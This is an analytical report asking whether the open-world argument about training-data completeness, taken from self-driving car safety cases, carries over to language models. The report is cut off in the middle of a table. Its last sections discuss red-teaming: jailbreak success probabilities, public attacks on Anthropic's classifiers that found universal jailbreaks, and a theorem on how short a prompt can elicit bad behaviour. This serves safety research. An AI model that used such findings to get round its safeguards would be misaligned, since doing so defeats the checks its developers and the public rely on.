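# Does the Open-World Argument About Training Data Apply to General-Purpose Language Models?

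## Why driving data cannot be shown to be complete

The open-world argument comes from the safety engineering of automated vehicles. Engineers argue that because nobody can list in advance every condition a vehicle might meet, nobody can show that its training data is complete, so a claim of safety cannot rest on that data. They developed the argument for machine-learning components that recognize signs and pedestrians or plan a vehicle's path. General-purpose language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, also learn from data, and developers release them without one fixed use. Whether the argument holds for them too depends on its assumptions, which are easiest to see in the case of driving.

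### Safety cases and operating domains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which allows some risk. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), safety-relevant incidents are inevitable once automated vehicles drive in real traffic, and international regulation requires a safety argument before a vehicle model can receive type approval, its official clearance.

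*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how engineers build a safety case. They identify hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm, and set safety requirements for the whole vehicle. From these they derive requirements for each component, such as the pedestrian detector, and gather evidence that the component meets them. Someone has to approve the case before release, and the manufacturer has to keep it valid for as long as the vehicle is in service.

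Every claim in the case holds only inside the operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions (roads, weather, speeds, times of day) under which the engineers designed the system to work. A manufacturer that declares only highways makes no claim about mountain roads. Hodge and colleagues describe this with sets, where W is everything the vehicle could meet, C is the part of W that the ODD covers, and M is the part of W that the trained model represents. The worrying region is inside C but outside M, where the manufacturer has claimed safety but the model has not learned enough. A rare traffic sign with only a few training images falls there, whereas a Chinese sign is outside C for a car built for the European market. For a car that can drive itself anywhere, which the industry calls level 5, C equals W.

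### Training data as a specification

A programmer who writes a braking controller can specify what it must do and check the code against that specification. Nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like, so developers collect labelled examples and let a training algorithm find the pattern. The examples partly replace a specification, and Hodge and colleagues call training data effectively an encoding of the requirements. Koopman (2018), a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about thirty years, was more critical in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, telling a NASA workshop that machine learning comes with no requirements and that training data is difficult to validate. On either view, a reviewer has to look at the data to learn what the developers required of the system, so the dataset becomes evidence in a safety case.

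Hodge and colleagues want such data to have four properties. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the same four for a component that detects stop signs on UK roads:

- Complete: the data cover the intended ODD.
- Relevant: the data contain nothing from outside the ODD. Hawkins's images came from German roads, so the developers had to remove signs that do not occur in the UK.
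- Accurate: collection, processing and labelling have introduced no distortions. A labeller must draw the box around the entire sign, even where something hides part of it.
- Balanced: rare classes appear often enough to learn from. Signs warning of particular wildlife were scarce, so the developers merged them into one class.

The open-world argument concerns data completeness, which means that a dataset represents every condition in a stated domain that matters for safety. A dataset without night images, for example, is incomplete if the car is to drive at night. Completeness is one of several dataset properties listed in the industry's own document on the subject, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which engineers cite as ISO/PAS 8800. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) names nine, including independence (no leakage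 between training and test data) and traceability. On that list, completeness covers safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data as well as the declared inputs.

An engineer can check whether a dataset is complete against a written list. Hawkins names six features that vary in front of the camera (rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscuration, damage), gives each three or four levels, and requires samples for every viable combination. That makes at most 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across all 43 sign classes in the collection. This is already more than the collection's roughly 52,000 images, though not every combination is viable. In the worked example, the developers find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. An auditor could check the combinations one by one, but could not check in the same way whether the list of six features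 is complete. Hawkins himself describes the list as simplified, and it leaves out snow.

### The argument in four premises

No paper in this literature sets out the open-world argument as numbered premises. The version below is this report's reconstruction from several papers.

1. Openness: nobody can list in advance all the conditions that the system will meet.
2. Finite sample: a dataset records finitely many conditions.
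3. Heavy tail: the rare conditions missing from the data together carry real risk.
4. Coverage: a learned system behaves reliably only where its data represent the condition.

Nobody can show that a driving dataset is complete, because the dataset is a finite sample of an open world. To show completeness, an engineer would have to compare the dataset with a full list of the conditions that matter and find none missing. In an open world, nobody can write that list. The engineer would not need it if the dataset recorded everything, but no finite sample of an open world can.

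Although nobody can show that a driving dataset is complete, a particular dataset might contain everything that matters, and a car trained on an incomplete one might still be safe. The further conclusion that a safety case cannot rest on the data depends on the argument's other two premises. If the missing conditions carried almost no risk in total, or if the system handled unfamiliar conditions about as well as familiar ones, the developer could defend a safety case built on the data without proving completeness.

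The developer is the one claiming safety, though, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. A critic of a particular safety case does not have to prove the heavy tail and the coverage premise. If nobody has ruled them out, the developer has not yet shown safety. Only the stronger conclusion, that no feasible amount of data could ever be enough, requires both premises to be true.

Of the four, openness has the best support. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, try to describe a single intersection. A list of lanes, lights, signs and road users may be enough for planning a path, but a description for a camera also needs illumination, weather, color and texture, and at the level of individual pixels the combinations are practically infinite. The ODD can therefore only be a coarse description of the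 relevant part of the world. The world also changes after the description is written. Nobody foresaw electric scooters, for example, and a detector trained on older datasets would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian. Nolte, Salem and colleagues argue in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) that an open environment causes the same uncertainty for any automated driving system, including one that follows hand-written rules. Learned systems differ in that their developers must also argue that the data are sufficient.

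The premise that driving data is a finite sample is trivially true, and the interesting question is how large the sample would have to be. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths by test driving alone. The fleets of the time would have taken tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Fleets have grown since. Abbaspour and colleagues report that by early 2026 Waymo had more than 100 million autonomous miles to learn from, and Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of driving under human supervision.

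Driving engineers mostly assume that a system's performance depends on how well its training data cover the situations it meets. *What Did I Learn?* (Braat, Buermann and colleagues, 2025) starts from the statement that performance depends on how closely the training data match the task. It describes the scenes in a driving dataset as graphs of objects and relations, and estimates a vehicle's competence in a new scene from how well the training set covers the scene's parts. *SCOUT* (2025), which presents a tool for measuring scenario coverage, starts from the similar premise that poor coverage lowers confidence that a system can handle novel situations, and that exposing the system to every possible event is impractical. Abrecht and colleagues state the premise more carefully. They note that a network may correctly handle an input it has never seen, but that a steady stream of unseen inputs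 makes mistakes more likely. Some mistakes are also harmless, as when a model confuses an unfamiliar sign ordering a stop with a familiar sign that means the same thing.

### The heavy tail

The heavy-tail premise rests on arithmetic in Koopman's 2018 talk, which can be illustrated with a vehicle that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. Testers drive it a billion miles, the equivalent of about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the testers meet every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the vehicle is just as dangerous at the start, but the testers meet only 1 percent of the kinds. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

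The general formula is simple if surprises arrive independently and at random. With N kinds, each occurring once per m miles, and T miles of testing followed by perfect fixes, the rate of surprises that remains is

(N / m) × e^(−T/m)

In the world with 100 kinds, T/m is 10 and the remaining surprises come about 22 billion miles apart. In the world with 100,000 kinds, T/m is 0.01 and testing barely lengthens the interval between surprises. Even Tesla's 9 billion miles would raise it only to about 1.09 million miles. Real roads presumably have both common and rare kinds. Testing then removes the common ones quickly, but progress slows because the rare ones, and the risk they pose, remain.

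Whether the real tail is that heavy is an open question, and Koopman has never claimed that it is. The 2018 slide on the subject has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, his summary of a position paper from the same year, says only that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. The premise is a well-motivated conjecture that a fleet operator could test against its own records. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, nearly all of the thousand surprises in a billion miles would be of a new kind, but with 100 kinds the operator would soon see only repeats.

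### What counts as an edge case

Training data can fall short in ways other than missing rare events. Koopman's 2026 essay for general readers, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes the training data as clusters of points, one from dry days and another from wet days. A damp road after rain lies between the clusters, and the model may treat it arbitrarily as dry or wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, and the model has no basis for any response. The usual remedy for such gaps is to collect more data.

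Collecting more data helps less with events that belong to the ordinary distribution but are very rare. Koopman uses a lottery as an example. Someone who studies a million Powerball tickets to learn what the game pays has only about a 0.3 percent chance of finding a grand prize, since the odds for each ticket are 1 in 292,201,338. Yet the grand prize is arguably the most important number in the game. Severe crashes are also very rare on any given mile, but they are what the safety case is about.

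Driving data can also miss new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a driver stops, lets the person cross and goes. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the driver waits until the worker flips the sign to "slow". People, poles and stop signs each appear in any good dataset. The scenes differ in whether the pole stands in the ground, and the vehicle has to infer that from clues such as a high-visibility vest, or a construction zone that may be around the corner. The checklist approach also fails for combinations like this because it would need too many cells. Hawkins's six features gave 1,728 cells, and another twenty features with three levels each would multiply that by about 3.5 billion.

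Koopman defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represent, however common it is on the road. Heavy parkas in summer count as edge cases, and so do ordinary construction vests if the developers kept the training cars away from construction zones. This definition is useful, but Koopman overreaches when he adds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition an encounter with something it was under-trained on. If every error is a sign of missing data, no observation could contradict the coverage premise, and it is no longer a claim about how models behave. Koopman expects objections on this point, and he himself reports that retraining on a known error sometimes fails to fix it.

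Developers once hoped to capture every edge case by collecting enough data, and Koopman says they spent a few tens of billions of dollars learning that they couldn't. He thinks safety depends on whether they can catch enough edge cases that people are willing to live with the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. His answer is "perhaps", and he thinks it is easily a decade away. In the meantime, robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to help when the vehicle is unsure. This only works if the vehicle recognizes that it is unsure, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

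### Arguing for "sufficient" completeness

Some engineers think a more modest kind of completeness is achievable. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, work on schemes that divide traffic into categories of scenario, from which testers can draw up a catalog of tests. They distinguish completeness from coverage. A scheme is either complete or not, depending on whether its categories adequately capture all the driving situations relevant to a given use. Coverage measures the extent to which a set of concrete scenarios or values represents the ODD. They accept openness at the level of concrete scenarios, because nobody can describe every one in a continuous space.

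Their method is a goal structure, a tree with the claim "the scenario concept is complete" at the top and subgoals beneath it for road layout, moving objects, weather and so on. They argue for a subgoal indirectly, by stating the counter-hypothesis, for instance that the list of basic interactions between the vehicle and another road user has a gap, and looking for evidence to refute it. As a trial, they ran detection rules for these basic interactions over inD, a public dataset with 13,499 recorded trajectories from four German intersections. The rules found 59,253 instances, and every second of the recordings was assigned to at least one. As the amount of data grew, new types stopped appearing, which they call saturation.

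Saturation is real but limited evidence of completeness, since a heavy tail of interaction types would have kept the curve rising. Glasmacher and colleagues say that inD is far from complete for any reasonable ODD, leave perception out entirely, and warn that a scheme that is complete today may not be once new kinds of road user appear. A more important limit for the open-world argument is that a category such as "following another vehicle" is covered quickly, and it counts as covered whether the vehicle ahead is a sedan or a trailer shedding mattresses. The surprises that worry Koopman can all occur inside categories that the scheme already has. A complete set of categories therefore helps a tester decide what to try, but it is much weaker evidence that a model has learned what it needs within each one.

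The standards require developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that the data is complete. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by limitations in a system's design rather than by a breakdown. As Abrecht and colleagues explain, it divides scenarios into known and unknown, and developers must validate that the residual risk from the unknown ones is acceptable. After release, they must monitor vehicles in the field to check that estimate and to catch new risks as the world changes. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach to AI components. In that document, ISO explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low residual risk, so each project must build its own assurance argument. Developers set requirements for the dataset, trace them to the safety requirements, analyze where the data might be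 insufficient, take countermeasures, and argue that the remaining risk is tolerable. ISO published the document in December 2024 and already lists it for revision.

This is a reasonable answer to the open-world argument. Developers who follow the standards accept that they cannot demonstrate completeness, so they treat the data as one support among several. The weakest part is the estimate of risk from unknown scenarios. If developers base it on test miles, they need the mileages that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and a heavy tail makes those miles less informative than they look. Nolte and colleagues conclude that because developers can reduce residual risk but never eliminate it, they have to keep monitoring after release and, in severe cases, ground the fleet until they have fixed the problem.

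All of these methods, from Hawkins's table of features to the estimate of residual risk, start from a declared domain, which a language model normally lacks. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing (pretraining), then trains it in how to behave, for example to follow instructions and refuse some of them (post-training). The same model can then draft a contract, debug a program or answer a medical question. Some researchers now propose ODDs for such models, but the developer does not release the model for any one of these uses or state the conditions under which it should work.

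## What a language model's training data would have to cover

The first two premises seem to apply to language models, because their training data is finite and nobody can list in advance what people will type. But the open-world argument's conclusion that nobody can show a dataset to be complete assumes "complete" has a meaning, and that meaning is much less clear for a language model than for a car.

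### Complete for what, and how closely

Let D be a domain, S a dataset and e a tolerance. S is complete for D, within e, if every safety-relevant condition in D lies within e of some item in S. In symbols:

for every safety-relevant x in D, there is an s in S with distance(x, s) ≤ e

If e is zero, S must record every condition exactly, but if e is large enough, one photograph of one road covers all the roads in the world. A safety case needs an e small enough that a correct response to s is also a correct response to x. Checking completeness therefore requires a defined domain, a way to tell which of its conditions matter for safety, and a measure of similarity.

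Aviation engineers sometimes have all of these. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the European aviation regulator's requirement that test data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD) of a machine-learning component. Its example is a system that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the seconds left until closest approach, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these variables into bins, such as 30-foot bands of altitude and one-second steps of time, gives 55,296,000 combinations. The bins play the role of e, since two encounters in the same combination count as the same.

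They then cut the number of combinations to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignoring the previous advice. They also removed combinations that cannot physically lead to a near collision, since these need no data. For example, an aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute moves at most about 530 feet in ten seconds, so a 700-foot gap with ten seconds left cannot shrink to the 100 feet that counts as a near collision. After they also dropped encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart, 76,416 combinations remained. The existing 1.97 million rows of data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.6 percent.

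This is a proof of concept, and the biggest reduction came from assuming that the other aircraft flies level, which a real safety case could not do. Still, "complete" has a definite meaning here, and an engineer can work through the list of missing combinations. Stefani and colleagues warn that one scenario is enough to cover a combination, so coverage shows that a region was tested but not that the model behaves correctly there. Their method also leaves out purely categorical parameters, because they have no order or scale to divide into bins. The task a user wants a language model to do is one such parameter.

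### A claim without a domain

Formal safety arguments make the need for D explicit. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) formalizes the safety argument for a pedestrian detector. One premise is that the training data faithfully approximates the ODD, and the notation includes a function that returns true exactly when an image belongs to the ODD. The EU's AI Act similarly requires the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems to be, as far as possible, "complete in view of the intended purpose" (European Commission, *Article 10*). A general-purpose model on its own has no single intended purpose, and nobody can write a function that identifies which inputs belong to its domain.

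Narrower systems have a milder form of this problem. In interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), six practitioners described missing requirements on data variety and missing completeness criteria, and three said that an unclear design domain makes it hard to specify the data at all. The study also lists as a challenge that the design domain depends on the data available. A developer might therefore be tempted to define D as whatever S covers. The dataset would then be complete by construction, but this would not show that it covers what users will do.

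A developer might instead reply that the domain D is everything, as it is for a level 5 car, but that would not help in choosing a measure of similarity. A level 5 car has one task, so engineers can ignore any difference between two scenes that could not contribute to a crash or a similar harm on the road. A chatbot has many tasks, and a detail that is irrelevant to driving, such as the color of a parked car, can matter to someone who asks for a description of a photograph for an insurance claim. If D is every text for every purpose, almost any difference between two inputs could matter to somebody.

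The claim that a dataset is complete for German highways is definite, though nobody can prove it, while the claim that a language model's training data is complete is undefined until someone specifies the domain D. If a company does so, for example by using the model only to answer tax questions from residents of one country, the claim becomes definite and the driving argument applies to it. How strongly it applies depends on D. If users can only pick from twenty fixed questions, an auditor can check all twenty, but if they can type freely, the domain is open again.

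A developer cannot base a safety case on a claim that nobody has managed to state, so the open-world argument's conclusion holds for an undeclared domain even without considering the heavy tail.

### Counting prompts

Large numbers are a popular shortcut to the same conclusion. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 1,000 tokens (a page or two of text) is

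200,000^1,000 ≈ 10^5,301

A corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most about 10^13 sequences of that length, so the fraction it covers is practically zero.

The number of possible prompts, 10^5,301, does not settle the question, because there are even more possible camera images and engineers still build useful stop-sign detectors. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), a survey of methods for machine-learning safety, gives the example of a small grey-scale image, 256 by 256 pixels with 256 shades each. There are about 10^157,826 such images, and most of them are static, just as most possible prompts are gibberish. The survey distinguishes the inputs a model can accept from those it should expect in its intended use, which it says are likely to form a much smaller region. A program that counts the words in a prompt also has 10^5,301 possible inputs, and it needs no training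 data.

Coverage depends on whether the inputs fall into a finite set of kinds, each with a shared correct response. Nearly all images of stop signs on fixed poles call for the same response, as do the many ways of asking a shop's chatbot when the shop opens. If the kinds are few and someone can list them, a modest dataset can cover a vast number of inputs.

Open-ended requests are harder to cover. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can feasibly list all the common-sense constraints on a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language. For example, it should keep peanuts away from people who are allergic to them, cut up a blueberry before giving it to a one-year-old, and keep blankets off space heaters. They also ask what "out of distribution" could mean for a system trained on the internet. They give examples but no proof,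 and the set of constraints might still be finite. But a safety case needs the list, so for that purpose a finite set that nobody can write down is not much better than an infinite one.

### One question, several safe answers

The right answer to "Which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when you mix them?" depends on the context. Someone about to clean a bathroom should get a straight answer, including the warning to keep bleach away from ammonia, but someone who wrote two messages earlier about wanting to hurt a flatmate should not. In a learning app for small children, a good answer might be one line of warning and a suggestion to ask an adult.

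The sentence is identical in all three cases, so any measure that compares only the sentences puts them at distance zero, and no choice of e will separate them. Making the asker and the setting part of the condition helps only when the input shows them, as the earlier messages about the flatmate do. Often it doesn't. In the stop-sign example from driving, a camera can see the construction worker's vest, but a person who plans to use the gas can leave that plan out of the message. More training data cannot teach a model to tell apart two situations that look the same in its input.

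Developers handle this by choosing a default. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a constitution describing how it wants them to behave. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, the document covers this question and tells the model to assume good intent and offer the information. That default is sensible because most people who ask probably want to avoid the gas. It also reduces the number of kinds, because one response serves nearly every asker. But it rests on a judgment about who asks and how much harm a wrong answer would do, and that judgment doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

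### The engineer's domain and the model's

Even if someone stated a domain and a measure of similarity, both would describe the world as an engineer sees it. Ryan and McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that a learned component works with its own domain, built from arrays of numbers, which does not match the engineer's. In their example, an object detector labels street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. Engineers should not assume that the conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, are also the ones that are hard for the model.

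They argue that tightening the human description and adding data will at best close a few more gaps, and may give false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find its actual domain, then build safeguards around the gaps. They say they do not know how feasible this is. The paper is a short position statement, and its two examples show that mismatches happen, but not how common they are.

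The point still bears on the definition, because the distance that matters for safety is how far apart situations are in the model's representations. If the model treats x like s, a good example of s helps with x, however different the two look to a person. Stefani and colleagues concede that their own method measures coverage over input variables, while the model may represent different inputs as close together and similar inputs as far apart. A language model learns from human writing, so it may group situations more as people do than a pixel-based detector does, but this is a guess that a safety case would have to test.

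### How the domain grows beyond the prompt

Openness is also a stronger premise for language models than for cars, for reasons that have little to do with the variety of text.

A chat assistant's function changes with every user, because users choose the task. Hodge and colleagues point out that a change of function changes the data distribution even when the building stays the same, so a cleaning robot and a delivery robot in the same hospital meet different data. The assistant's developer may not even know all its functions. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that people discover such a model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand. They add that its behavior depends on the prompts, retrieved documents and tools around it, so nobody can assess its safety apart from that system.

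The input also includes more than the prompt. A model may read a whole contract, a log file or a web page that one of its tools fetched, and a clause on page 3 can change the correct response to a question about page 200. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* treats ordinary inputs, inputs distorted by failures elsewhere in the system, and inputs crafted by an attacker as separate spaces, and recommends assessing completeness for each. In a camera-based system, a fly on the lens belongs to the ordinary inputs and a cracked lens to the failures. For a language model, a normal web page, one cut off halfway by a faulty tool and one with planted instructions all arrive as text through the same channel, so the three spaces are hard to separate.

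When a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task in several steps, its own actions change the situations it meets later. An agent that renames a folder must then work in a file system where older scripts no longer find their files. A dataset recorded from careful human programmers may contain no such situation, because they would not have renamed the folder. Sinha and colleagues give a physical example, in which a robot loosens a container's lid early in a task and so makes some ways of gripping the container unsafe later. For systems that learn by acting, Hodge and colleagues say that full assurance would require exploring every pair of state and action. Cars also influence their surroundings, since a car that brakes changes what the driver behind does, but they do not alter the road itself.

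Finally, language and the world change after training. Hodge and colleagues distinguish a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from a concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct label changes. New slang for a drug is a covariate shift. If regulators withdraw a medicine, a question about its dose undergoes a concept shift, because last year's answer to the same question is now dangerous. A dataset that was complete at release would become incomplete even if nobody changed it. Lee and colleagues see recent AI safety cases moving "from completeness to adaptability", so that an argument's credibility depends on whether its owners can revise it. Revising the argument is a reasonable response to change, provided someone notices the change in time.

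### Which data would have to be complete

For a language model, "complete" could describe the pretraining corpus, the post-training examples of proper conduct, the test set or the list of hazards. Even a single driving component can have several datasets. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component, argues separately for its development, internal test and verification data.

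A complete pretraining corpus would cover every subject that could come up, but most of its text would not indicate whether a model should repeat it. Completeness can also reduce safety. Including everything ever published on poison gas makes a corpus more complete, but also more useful to someone who wants to poison people. For a safety argument, the corpus need not be complete, but it must contain enough knowledge for the model to recognize dangers such as mixing bleach and ammonia.

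Post-training examples are the closest match to a driving engineer's labelled images, because they pair a situation with the conduct the developer wants. If a developer argues that the model is safe because its training showed it what to do, these examples would have to be complete. Anthropic does not aim for complete coverage. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", and they prefer to cultivate judgment that the model can apply to new cases. They expect the document to be unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in places. They also concede that relying on judgment sacrifices some predictability, transparency and ease of evaluation, the qualities a reviewer of a safety case would most want.

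A test set has to be complete only if testers claim to have tried everything that matters. Stefani and colleagues apply this strict standard and require every combination, likely or not. Testers can instead sample cases in proportion to how often they occur in use, which supports a claim about the average failure rate without covering everything. They would need to know the deployment distribution, the actual mix of inputs and situations the system encounters in use, but nobody knows it before release and it changes afterwards.

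The list of hazards names ways the system could lead to harm and contains no training data. An argument that starts from unacceptable outcomes would need this list to be complete. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) asks developers to understand every way a machine-learning component can contribute to a hazardous event, using a structured review such as a hazard and operability study. A checklist can help, but experts still have to judge whether the list is sufficient. The open-world problem therefore applies to hazards too, though a list of harms should be far shorter than a list of everything people might type.

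## How deliberate search for failures changes the risk from rare inputs

Rare driving conditions mostly occur as often as weather, traffic and chance produce them, so they matter only if their combined risk is large, as the heavy-tail premise claims. Ordinary users of a language model also produce rare inputs by chance, but some people deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail, and they can type those inputs without waiting for them to come up.

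### Two measures of risk

For ordinary use, let p(x) be the share of input x in the deployment distribution and s(x) the harm to expect from the system's response to it. The average risk per input is

R = sum over all x of p(x) × s(x)

An input that makes up a billionth of all traffic adds a billionth of its harm to R. For someone who searches on purpose, the relevant number is the probability of at least one success in n attempts. If every attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, that probability is

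F(n) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1 in 10,000, a single ordinary query has a 0.01 percent chance of producing a failure. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 9.5 percent chance of finding at least one, and after 10,000 attempts the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63 percent.

Unlike most ordinary users who get a bad answer, a searcher wanted it, probably aimed for a harmful kind of failure, and may be able to reuse the input or pass it on. If the input works reliably, anyone who has it can produce the failure almost every time. Repetition alone doesn't set searchers apart, because ten thousand ordinary users who each ask one question also have a 63 percent chance that at least one of them gets a failure, and R already accounts for this.

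The q in the formula also differs from the frequency of failures in ordinary use, because it depends on what the searcher tries. A skilled searcher may quickly find an input that ordinary users would type once in a trillion prompts, while another input may be one that nobody can find. Rarity in ordinary use therefore no longer limits the risk, but the difficulty of the search still does.

The open-world argument doesn't need a heavy tail to apply to deliberate misuse. One weakness is enough if somebody can find it and the model's answer helps them do serious damage. For accidental harm, such as wrong advice about a medicine, whether the tail is heavy is an open question, as it is in driving.

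### When attempts are not independent

The 63 percent figure assumes independent attempts, but people learn from what failed, so F(n) is too low for a searcher who learns. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model protected by classifiers, separate models trained to block certain content, in this case about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 chats over a week, spending roughly 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. The later successes fit people building on earlier attempts, although the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also have contributed.

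The formula can also overestimate the chance of success. Suppose one searcher in 10,000 has an approach that always works, and everyone else's approach always fails. The average success rate per attempt is still 1 in 10,000, but a randomly chosen searcher has a 0.01 percent chance of success whether they try once or 10,000 times. Real searchers are presumably somewhere between these cases.

The developer can also interfere with attempts to find failures. Anthropic notes that its public test gave participants an automatic grader, whereas a real attacker could check a dangerous answer only by trying to follow it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and close any gap it found. Such interference limits the number of attempts, n, only while the developer controls access. The developer of an open-weight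 model, which anyone can download and run, cannot watch the attempts or withdraw a flawed version.

### What the Wolf theorem proves

Could a developer make failures so rare that no realistic search would find them? Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions rarity gives very little protection. They write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture,

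P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before anyone types a prompt. Since any distribution can be split into two parts like this, the substance is in two further conditions:

- The bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt. On a scale from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), its expected score never rises above some negative number γ.
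- The two components stay distinguishable. However long a text drawn from P₋ becomes, the next sentence is on average more likely under P₋ than under P₊, by more than a fixed amount β on a logarithmic scale.

Given these conditions, for any small ε there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the whole model's expected score falls below γ + ε, so that it behaves almost as badly as its bad component. The reason is Bayesian. Each sentence of such a prompt is evidence for P₋ and multiplies its odds by a factor of about e^β, so the required length grows only with the logarithm of the component's rarity.

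Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for models of the Llama family. With values of 18 and 5, and ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of between four and five sentences. If further training made the bad component a million times rarer, the prompt would need fewer than three extra sentences. In their experiment, a Llama 2 chat model switched to the bad behavior at about the length they predicted, roughly three sentences.

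Wolf and colleagues summarize their theorem as covering any behavior with a finite probability of being exhibited. That phrase is too broad, because a language model usually gives every string of text some tiny probability. The theorem's two conditions narrow it, and the first is very strong, since it requires a component that behaves badly even after a polite question about the weather. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such a component from a real model, so they used separately trained stand-ins. They also score only the next sentence. A model that produces one hostile sentence meets their definition, but a person planning an attack would need pages of accurate instructions.

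Deployed systems can also fall outside the theorem by limiting prompt length, which Wolf and colleagues suggest might serve as a guardrail. A booking form with room for ten words might benefit, but an assistant that reads whole contracts has to accept far more than five sentences. The formula also gives a sufficient length, and a shorter prompt may work, so staying under the limit would not prove safety.

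Filters are the more important difference. The theorem covers the text that a fixed model generates, but a classifier that blocks a prompt or cuts off an answer changes what reaches the user, so the combined system may not be the kind of mixture the proof assumes. The classifier also learned from data, though, and may have its own failures that a searcher could find. We would need experiments to measure how hard they are to find.

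### How well safeguards have held up

Anthropic trained its first classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The main measure of an attack is whether it is a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for success on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

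The prototype refused too many harmless requests. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts from 86 to 4.4 percent, while raising refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. But the 4.4 percent is an average over a fixed list of prompts. If each independent attempt had that chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one answer. In the public test of February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak.

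The developer Simon Willison objected on his blog that a jailbreak which works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the stricter target of a universal jailbreak because a non-expert, who cannot check the answers, would need reliable and detailed help with most steps of a long process. This is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the worst case. But someone who already knows most of the process may need help with only one step, so a partial success could be enough for them.

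Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the defense in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
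|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
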